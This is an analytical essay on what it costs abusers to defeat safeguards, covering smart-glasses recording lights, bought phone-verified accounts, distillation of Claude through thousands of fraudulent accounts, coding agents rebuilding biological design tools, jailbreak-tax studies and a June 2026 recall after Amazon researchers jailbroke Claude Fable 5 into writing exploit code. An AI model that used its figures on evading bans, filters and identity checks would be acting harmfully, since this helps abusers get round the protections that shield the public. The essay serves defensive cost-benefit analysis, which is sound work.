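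A physical shutter is simpler. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) describes a study by Koelle and colleagues in which participants found status lights too subtle and strongly preferred a shutter that visibly blocks the camera. A shutter is also probably harder to defeat, because an abuser would need a camera that films while the shutter appears closed. Glasses with a disabled light already look the same as glasses that aren't recording. Bystanders would still have to be close enough to see the shutter.

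Meta's action against sellers makes the service harder to find and riskier to offer. The company says it has removed thousands of advertisements and listings, and according to Quartz (2026) it has also threatened to sue sellers who operate entirely outside its platforms. BGR still quickly found several active listings after Meta described its removals. Reported fees rose from $60 in October 2025 to $100 in June 2026, which might reflect this pressure, but two quotes from different sellers are too few to show a trend. Enforcement also has to include the covers, which Engadget found on Amazon and other large shopping sites.

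A law could impose penalties that Meta can't. Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603, introduced in June 2026, would make it illegal to manufacture, sell or record with smart glasses that lack a working light. Littlechild (2026) explains in *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses* that it would also fine retailers. The wearer would face punishment as well as the seller, and the bill would cover manufacturers other than Meta. Without such a law, an abuser can avoid Meta's safeguards by buying another company's glasses without a light, if they suit him equally well.

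Other measures don't depend on the light. Hong (2026) reports in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* that Nearby Glasses, a free app that warns people when Meta's glasses are close, has had more than 100,000 downloads. The app may still detect a wearer who has disabled the light, but it may also warn people about a wearer who is only listening to music. In July 2026, New York's court system banned camera eyewear from more than 1,240 courthouses. A $2 cover for the light doesn't get around the ban, because the wearer would have to hide the whole pair of glasses.

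## Rate limits, account bans and identity checks

People openly sell extra accounts for getting round rate limits, just as they sell ways round recording lights. Researchers have published account prices since at least 2010, and these give a rough estimate of what an abuser pays to exceed a limit.

### How a limit becomes a price

Suppose a company allows each account *r* requests a day. Someone who wants *V* requests a day needs *V*/*r* accounts at once. If the company never bans anyone, he buys them once and can use them for as long as he likes. If it bans each account after an average of *T* days, he has to keep buying replacements. Each account then delivers *rT* requests before he loses it, so at a price of *a* per account he pays

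**account cost per request = *a* / (*rT*)**

Bans therefore turn a one-off cost into a per-use cost.

Most online platforms make new users confirm a phone number by text message, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a study in *Science*. Sellers charged an average of 26 cents to pass this check for a US account, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025).

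Suppose a chatbot requires the same check and allows 50 messages a day per account, and a scammer wants to send 100,000 messages a day for 30 days. He needs 2,000 accounts at once, which cost $520 in total if the company never bans any. If it bans each account after three days on average, he needs 20,000 accounts over the 30 days and pays $5,200, or 0.17 cents per message. If it catches him quickly enough that each account sends only 10 messages, he needs 300,000 accounts and pays $78,000, or 2.6 cents per message.

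Whether bans stop the scammer depends on how much each message earns. If one in 50,000 messages brings in $500, the average message earns one cent. The scam then stays profitable if each account is banned after three days, but not if it is banned after 10 messages.

In that last case, lowering the daily cap would hardly change his bill, because each account would still send 10 messages before the company banned it. He would just have to run more accounts at once. A lower cap would also annoy honest customers who use the chatbot heavily, while faster detection mostly affects abusers if it rarely bans the wrong people.

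### What accounts have cost

Before phone checks became common, websites relied mainly on CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people can solve but software supposedly can't, such as reading distorted letters. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied businesses that solve these puzzles for a fee, by buying from them and working for them. The price had fallen from about $10 per thousand puzzles in 2006 to as little as $1, and the workers earned between 50 cents and $1 per thousand.

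Human labour was so cheap that software could barely compete with it. If a program cost $10,000 to write and solved 30 percent of puzzles, it would have to attempt more than 65 million of them before it became cheaper than paying people 50 cents per thousand solved. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before that. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that automation was "a big waste of time".

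Anyone could pay to get past a CAPTCHA, so Motoyama and colleagues argued that websites should judge CAPTCHAs by how much they reduce abusers' profits. They used an estimate that a spam message earned about a thousandth of a cent. If a CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent to solve, a new email account is unprofitable until it has sent about 100 messages. Spammers lose money if a website shuts down their accounts before that point, and the website can save its more expensive checks for accounts that get close to 100 messages. The researchers warned that the earnings figure came from a single study of a different kind of spam, so the 100-message estimate is very rough.

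Phone checks raised the price of accounts much further. Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts on the black market. Sellers charged $85 to $500 per thousand, while a thousand Yahoo accounts cost about $8. Google disabled 68 percent of the first batch within a month, so a buyer would have needed to buy about 3,100 accounts, for $270 to $1,560, to have 1,000 still working at the end of the month.

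The price of these accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent during the study, as sellers found cheaper sources of phone numbers. The price recovered after Google restricted sign-ups from the phone carriers that abusers used most. Thomas and colleagues recommended that companies watch black-market prices for early warning that their defences are failing. That seems like good advice for AI companies too, since they can check the prices of their own accounts at almost no cost.

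The Cambridge researchers now do this for more than 500 platforms, using prices that sellers publish. Their country averages cover the year to July 2025.

| What the abuser buys | Date of price | Price each |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA solution | 2010 | From $0.001 |
| Yahoo account | 2014 | $0.008 |
| Phone-verified Google account | 2014 | $0.085 to $0.50 |
| Text-message check, Russia | 2024–25 | $0.08 |
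| Text-message check, UK | 2024–25 | $0.10 |
| Text-message check, US | 2024–25 | $0.26 |
| Text-message check, Australia | 2024–25 | $3.24 |
| Text-message check, Japan | 2024–25 | $4.93 |

Passing the check costs 19 times as much in Japan as in the US. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. But a platform that accepts numbers from anywhere gets little benefit from Japan's rules, because an abuser can register with a Russian or British number.

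Phone checks cost more to pass on platforms where the number's country matters to the abuser. WhatsApp and Telegram show other users the phone number, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local one. Worldwide, passing a check cost an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and 89 cents for Telegram, compared with 10 cents for X or Instagram. In the month before national elections, prices rose by 15 percent for WhatsApp and 12 percent for Telegram, while the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. An AI company that serves only certain countries could raise an abuser's costs by refusing numbers from other countries.

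The list price can also understate what a working account costs. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21 percent of the time and another's worked more than 90 percent of the time. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, each successful verification at a list price of 26 cents costs about $1.24 from the first seller and 29 cents from the second.

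Even so, Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". Removing fake accounts after sign-up has done little to change that. In an experiment by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 fake reactions such as likes and comments. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts that the researchers identified, the highest rate in the series, yet the service was still cheap. If platforms remove half the accounts before they are used, a buyer needs twice as many, which at 10 cents each raises the cost per usable account to only 20 cents.

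### Charging for every message

A company could put a price on each request instead of each account. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this for email, using computing time instead of money. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle before the recipient accepts the message. The puzzle takes seconds or minutes to solve, but the recipient can check the answer almost instantly. Someone who sends a few emails a day would hardly notice, while a spammer would run out of computing time.

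Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spamming unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection. Advertisers paid roughly 0.005 cents per email, so the computer had to send 20,000 emails a day to break even. A day has 86,400 seconds, so spamming at that price would lose money if the puzzle took more than about 4.3 seconds per email.

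But spammers could respond by charging more. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per email, and about three emails in 100,000 led to a sale. At that price, an advertiser would spend about $33 on emails for each sale, which was still worthwhile for mortgages, mobile phones and fake medicines. A spammer who charged 0.1 cents would need to send only 2,000 emails a day to break even, so the puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds per email to prevent a profit.

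Spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles then available took four times as long on the slowest computers as on the fastest. A puzzle that limited the fastest machines to 2,000 emails a day would therefore limit the slowest to about 500, only about eight times the 60 or so legitimate emails that the average computer sent each day.

Spammers also hijacked other people's computers, so the cost of a machine did not matter to them. Laurie and Clayton therefore calculated what spammers could do with a million hijacked machines. To keep spam down to 1 percent of the volume of legitimate email, each machine could send no more than 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes to solve for each message.

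A sending limit can block legitimate email from heavy senders even when the average sender stays under it. In records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, the limit of 2,000 emails a day would have blocked some legitimate email from 0.6 percent of senders, and the limit of 250 from 1.6 percent. Those figures assume that every customer leaves the computer on all day to solve puzzles, as a spammer would. Measured by the hour, the limits would have affected 5 and 13 percent of senders, respectively.

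The scheme failed because spam remained profitable at volumes that some honest people also reached. Rate limits on AI services work badly for the same reason if abuse is profitable at request volumes that honest customers also reach. They work well if even the smallest profitable abuse needs thousands of times more requests than the busiest honest customer makes.

One option is to require more work from strangers than from known customers. *Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025) describes puzzles for connected devices that get easier as a client builds a good reputation. This spares most honest users the harder puzzles, but it gives abusers a reason to acquire accounts with a good reputation, so the protection again depends on how much those accounts cost.

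### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest published evasion of an AI company's limits involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its model Claude without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

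These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and it used them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Fortune (2026) also asked where standard industry practice begins.

If the figures are right, each account delivered an average of about 670 exchanges. At the US price of 26 cents each, phone checks for 24,000 accounts would have cost about $6,200, or 0.04 cents per exchange. At the Japanese price, they would have cost about $118,000. The copiers probably paid more than $6,200, because Anthropic says they bought access through resellers, who presumably wanted a profit. They also had to pay to use the model, unless the accounts came with free credit.

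Bans did not stop the campaigns, because new accounts replaced the banned ones. According to Anthropic, one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax valued the newest capabilities most.

Anthropic says that distillation lets a competitor acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them, but it doesn't estimate the saving. Suppose it was $10 million. With 24,000 accounts, each account would have had to cost more than $417 to make copying unprofitable. If Anthropic had banned each account after 10 exchanges, the copiers would have needed 1.6 million accounts, which at 26 cents each would still have cost only about $416,000. Combining early bans with more expensive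 accounts would have worked much better, because any price above $6.25 per account would then have made copying unprofitable. That is not far above what a phone check costs in Japan.

Detecting the copying so early would be difficult because a single request can look normal. Anthropic recognised the campaigns from patterns across many accounts, such as huge numbers of similar requests about the same narrow skill. It has since strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudulent accounts most often exploited. It also shares what it learns with other AI companies and cloud providers, which should make it harder for a banned reseller to move to a rival.

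Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making the answers worse for customers. This would reduce copiers' gains rather than raise their costs, and it would work even on undetected accounts.

### Checking who the customer is

An identity check can raise the price of an account from cents to many dollars. It also makes punishment more likely, because the company knows whom to report.

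But verified accounts are also for sale. *Account Farmers and Sellers*, by the security firm DomainTools, describes sellers who offer TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check. Others sell Google advertising accounts with a trusted status for between £5 and €300. At €300 each, one account may be a minor expense for a fraudster, but 24,000 would cost €7.2 million, if the sellers could supply that many.

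Identity checks also put off honest customers who lack the right documents or don't want to give them to an AI company. A company can limit this burden by checking only the people who want its most dangerous capabilities. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends this approach for AI systems that help design proteins or other molecules. It sets stricter conditions for riskier tools and varies them by the type of access a user wants. NTI, which interviewed more than 20 experts, wants developers to balance security against fair access for legitimate scientists.

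To get into such a scheme, an abuser would need a convincing scientific background or the help of someone who has one. Neither is sold in bulk, so getting approved probably costs far more than passing a phone check. The scheme may also deter abusers who could afford approval, because the developer can watch what approved users do with the tool.

### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Restricting access to a tool achieves little if people can cheaply make their own. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black of GovAI warn that these agents could help people get round safeguards by building or modifying harmful biological tools.

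In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio published a test of this, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked four coding agents to rebuild selected functions of three biological AI tools. Two of the tools, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3, help design proteins, and anybody can download them. The third is a molecular design tool that the researchers did not name. Its developers have published a paper about it but have not released the software.

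Each agent received the training data and either the paper's abstract or the full paper. It had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to write and train a replacement for the original tool. The researchers scored each replacement on one measure, as a percentage of the original's result. Every agent had three attempts under each condition, for 72 in all.

| Tool | Average cost per attempt | Best result with the full paper |
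|---|---|---|
| Unnamed molecular design tool | $12.73 | Matched the original |
| ProteinMPNN | $19.22 | 112.5% of the original's score |
| RFdiffusion3 | $31.24 | No clear success |

All four agents roughly matched the unnamed tool's score, and two of them were open-weight models. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part in the experiment, but an abuser could use one of the open-weight models instead.

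Withholding most of the paper made little difference. For ProteinMPNN, the average score was 84.5 percent with only the abstract and 92.2 percent with the full paper. For the unnamed tool, the full paper did not help, though the scores were already so high that they could hardly improve.

The agents did not reproduce RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions scored well but looked up known protein structures instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60 percent and produced a much narrower range of shapes than the original. However, the developers' own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours, so the agents may mainly have lacked computing time.

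A matching score doesn't mean an agent rebuilt the whole tool. For the unnamed tool, the researchers measured how many proposed molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful or harmful. The agents may also have remembered some of the published code. An automated reviewer found possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only three of the 24 at the unnamed tool.

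The prices also leave out the training data, which the researchers supplied, and the time of the person giving the instructions. If the data are hard to get, rebuilding could cost far more than $13. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore call for more work on controlling access to data.

The cost of rebuilding a tool limits how much any restriction on it can deter abusers. Suppose an abuser could make an equally good copy for $2,000, including the data and his own time. He would not pay more than $2,000 for access to the original, even if it was worth $50,000 to him. Raising the price of a false identity from $5,000 to $20,000 would change nothing, because he would already have chosen to rebuild. If his copy would be worse, he would pay up to $2,000 plus whatever the difference in quality was worth to him.

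### Which misuse limits can deter

How well a limit deters misuse depends mostly on how many requests the abuser needs. The next table compares the cost of four kinds of misuse, assuming that the company bans an account after 150 requests. Accounts cost either 26 cents or $50, an invented price for an account with a strict identity check. The figure of 875 requests is for the jailbreak search in the invented example from the discussion of FAR.AI's prices.

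| Misuse | Requests | Accounts | Cost at $0.26 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful answer or fake picture | 1 | 1 | $0.26 | $50 |
| A search for a jailbreak | 875 | 6 | $1.56 | $300 |
| A month of scam messages | 3 million | 20,000 | $5,200 | $1 million |
| Copying a model | 16 million | About 107,000 | $28,000 | $5.3 million |

When an account costs 26 cents, even the copier spends little compared with what he might gain. If an account cost $50, the scammer would have to earn 33 cents per message just to cover the accounts, and most bulk fraud would probably stop. The copier might continue if he expected to save $10 million, so the company would also have to detect him sooner.

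Repeated attempts to find a jailbreak fall in between. They need few requests, but the requests are openly harmful, so the company can ban the accounts much faster. If it bans each account after 10 requests, the search takes 88 accounts, which cost $4,400 at $50 each. That would deter many casual attackers, but only until somebody publishes a working jailbreak.

Rate limits and bans can do very little about someone who needs a single answer or a single fake picture. They never reach the cap, and a ban comes after they have what they wanted. If they already have an ordinary account, they don't have to pay for a new one. Singh and colleagues accept this limitation of their puzzles, which target repeated attacks for profit rather than attacks that succeed in one step.

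An identity check can still deter some of these people through the risk of punishment. A man who wants to humiliate a colleague with a fake picture may reconsider if the company has a copy of his passport. Someone willing to die in an attack probably won't, so the company has to rely on refusing his request.

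## Measuring what an abuser gains

Researchers can put a price on defeating a safeguard by buying a fake account or paying someone to look for a jailbreak, but they have to infer what an abuser gains. The most careful attempts are experiments that give AI to some people but not to others and compare how well the two groups do.

The result depends on what the second group has instead. In an invented example, a man attempts a task that he can't do unaided. His chance of success is 50 percent with a search engine, 55 percent with a free open-weight model and 60 percent with the best chatbot. The chatbot adds 60 percentage points compared with nothing, 10 compared with the search engine and 5 compared with the free model. Only the last 5 points give him a reason to defeat the chatbot's safeguards, because he can get the other 55 from the free model.

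The trials described below compare AI with the internet alone, so they measure the uplift from AI in general. That uplift is probably larger than what an abuser gains by getting past one company's refusal layer.

### Novices with and without AI

AI helps beginners a great deal in writing laboratory plans. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write step-by-step protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

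The 4.7 figure compares the odds of success, so it doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would have been one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54 percent for the group with AI, which is 2.7 times as high. If only 5 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would have been about 20 percent, or four times as high.

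Someone who has written a feasible protocol would still have to obtain the materials, equip a laboratory, carry out every step, and then find a way to hurt people with the result.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of computer work. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with such a background and some programming experience attempted longer coding tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the AI alone, so some of them must have ignored or spoiled good answers. These tasks are even further from real harm than a protocol, because most test knowledge a person would use at only one point in a long project.

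By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It remained unclear whether a beginner could apply that knowledge in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no other teaching or instructions.

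The tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease.

| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

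Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. AI seemed to help people grow cells. Those with AI finished that task about six days sooner, but the difference in success was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI got that far.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible both with AI making no difference and with AI doubling a novice's chances.

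People disagreed about why AI had helped so little. One explanation was that the work requires tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a video can show how the work is done more directly than a written answer can.

Bad advice from the AI also explains part of the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. They found that only 29 people in the AI group used the right pieces of DNA and the right method in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the bench may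 have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21 percent, and hands-on work may have been less of an obstacle than the original analysis suggested.

Choosing the pieces is a computer task, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. They also cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find a larger effect. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The argument rests on the writers' laboratory experience, not on an experiment, but the trial gives it some support. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners.

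The trial was still far from a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. A real abuser would have to set up the laboratory in secret and join the steps. But he might have more than eight weeks and might not be a novice. An experienced biologist can better spot a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question, so he could gain more from the same model.

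In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to connect the laboratory result to harm. They surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks, so most respondents expected AI to help much more than it did.

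The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent when they learned the results. When they imagined a later trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, their median rose to 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore led them to only slightly more than double their original estimate of the risk. These are opinions about very rare events, but they suggest that an uplift figure from a laboratory doesn't measure the increase in harm.

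### Extra money from AI-assisted fraud

Fraud should be easier to study because the gain is money. But many scams involving AI would have earned something without it, so the total that people lose to them is not the gain from AI.

In a hypothetical fraud campaign of 10,000 messages, each victim pays $500. The fraudster can hire people to write the messages, use a free open-weight model, or jailbreak a leading chatbot that writes slightly better ones.

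| Who writes the messages | Victims | Takings | Writing cost | Profit before any jailbreak cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | 10 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Free open-weight model | 14 | $7,000 | $100 | $6,900 |
| Leading chatbot | 15 | $7,500 | $100 | $7,400 |

With the leading chatbot, the fraudster brings in $7,500 and ends up $3,400 better off than he would with hired writers. But jailbreaking it gains him only $500, because the free model would have given him the other $2,900. If the jailbreak costs $600, it loses him $100 over one campaign but gains him $400 over two, provided it still works the second time.

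To measure this gain, researchers would have to send comparable people messages written by each method and record how many pay. Counting clicks is easier and more ethical, but someone who clicks a link may not pay. The earnings estimates that Laurie and Clayton used in 2004 and Motoyama and colleagues used in 2010 can't replace this measurement, because they concern bulk email from long before chatbots could write it.

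A study that compared only how persuasive messages are could also miss the main benefit to the fraudster, which is that AI lets him profit from victims who weren't worth targeting before. Suppose a personal message earns $2 on average but costs $5 in labor to write. A sensible fraudster would not send it. If AI can write an equally convincing message for 5 cents, he makes an average of $1.95 on each one.

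### Secret filming and fake intimate images

For some kinds of abuse, money is a poor measure of both gain and harm. A man who buys a $17 kit of covers for the recording light on his glasses presumably values the footage at $17 or more, but we can't infer from his purchase what the women he films would lose if they found the videos online.

An abuser who films a woman may be motivated by sexual gratification, revenge or status among friends, and may never earn any money from the video. The woman may change jobs, avoid the place where he filmed her, or worry for years that copies will resurface. Her loss can keep growing after he has lost interest, because each person who shares the video may harm her further without giving him anything.

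The same is true of a synthetic intimate image, which someone may make in a few minutes. Counting images would be a poor measure of the harm, because a hundred pictures that one man keeps on his computer may do less damage than one that reaches a victim's whole school.

Better measures would include how many people the images depict, how far and for how long the images spread, and what the victims gave up as a result. Researchers could survey victims, but they would miss everyone who doesn't know that somebody filmed them. The answers would also be hard to compare with an abuser's costs, such as $17, because there is no agreed way to put a dollar value on a person's sense of safety.

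A filter on one image generator doesn't protect the victim of a determined abuser who can use an unguarded one. But many people who make abusive images may be acting on impulse. If the picture is worth only a few minutes' effort to them, a refusal could make them give up, even though another program would have produced it.

### Does a jailbreak spoil the answer?

The biology trial gave novices models without safety filters. A real abuser would usually have to jailbreak the model, which might make its answers worse.

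Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss without needing an expert to judge bomb instructions. They took mathematics and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them. For some tests they instructed or trained a model to refuse the whole subject, and for others they reworded sums so that they mentioned bombs or drugs. They then applied eight types of jailbreak and marked the answers. The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost, counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered:

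**jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy**

The tax reached 92 percent for the most damaging jailbreak. One model normally solved about 94 percent of the school mathematics problems it was given, so a tax of that size would leave it solving fewer than 8 percent. For other jailbreaks, the tax was close to zero. How often a jailbreak succeeded in getting answers did not predict the quality of those answers. The tax was also no lower for larger models.

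A year later, researchers at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy. The strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7 percent.

| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
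|---|---|---|
| Models | Three sizes of Llama 3.1, and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Jailbreaks | Eight types, mostly from academic research | 28, mostly from experienced red-teamers |
| Questions | Mathematics and biology that the models had learned or been told to refuse, or that sounded harmful | Biology that the models would answer anyway |
| Way of asking | Set by the jailbreak | Best of ten for each jailbreak and set of questions |
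| Loss of accuracy | From almost none to 92% | Average of 7.7% to 33.1%, depending on the model |

Each design has an advantage. Nikolić and colleagues measured the quality of answers that a model had first refused to give. Zhu and colleagues measured only how much a jailbreak worsens answers to questions that the model would have answered anyway, and most of their jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters. But they used much more capable models, and they tried ten ways of asking, which is closer to what an abuser does when he keeps improving his request. Neither team used actually harmful questions, so both had to assume that the loss in quality would be similar for those.

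The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both found some jailbreaks with almost no tax, and an abuser can choose one of those if it gets past the filters. In the 2026 study, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2 percent. It also got 92 to 100 percent of a set of harmful biology requests past the filters on three protected models. The average tax therefore matters mainly to people who can't find or afford the best jailbreaks.

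Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on difficult work. The Claude models lost more accuracy on questions that needed long reasoning than on questions that tested recall. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 performed a multi-step task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 percent on average. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to assume in their safety cases that a jailbreak will reduce performance unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

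Even a small jailbreak tax can remove much of an abuser's gain when the next best model is nearly as good. Suppose a leading model scores 80 on some task and a freely available one scores 70. An abuser would gain 10 points if the jailbreak did no damage. A tax of 7.7 percent lowers the leading model's score to about 74 and the abuser's gain to about 4. In the real results, on four of the five sets of questions, Opus 4.6 with a typical jailbreak did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did without one. The jailbreak was most valuable to someone who lacked unrestricted access to a model as good as Opus 4.5.

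### The Fable 5 recall

In June 2026, two of the world's most capable models were offline for almost three weeks because of a dispute about what an attacker gained from one jailbreak.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

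After learning of Amazon's report, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at once, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

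Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws as minor and already known, and argued that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. The company also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

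Anthropic's tests over the next two weeks supported the point about weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration. In the break-even condition, *G* was close to zero for everything in Amazon's report, because an attacker could have got the same results elsewhere with less trouble.

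The government explained much less of its reasoning in public. Anthropic said the letter it received cited national security but gave no details. Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official confirmed the order. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department lifted the order after reviewing national security concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). His wording suggests that officials wanted to check the model themselves before foreigners could use it.

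There was a reasonable case for doing so. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using that ability. Amazon's report showed what a few researchers had obtained with one method, and a hostile intelligence service might obtain more by developing it further. Officials heard about the method three days after the release and couldn't know how much attackers would eventually be able to do with it. Weaker models could find the same flaws, which was good evidence about those flaws but weaker evidence about others that somebody might look for next.

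A temporary suspension can make sense under that kind of uncertainty, even if the jailbreak later turns out to be trivial. If officials had seen a 1 percent chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, they could have justified a pause that cost up to $100 million. But a pause for hundreds of millions of users could easily cost more than that. The order was also an odd response to a faulty safeguard, since American criminals could use a jailbreak as well as foreign criminals could. It makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign governments.

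On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also offered the government more early access to its models. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* presents that offer as part of what ended the dispute. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

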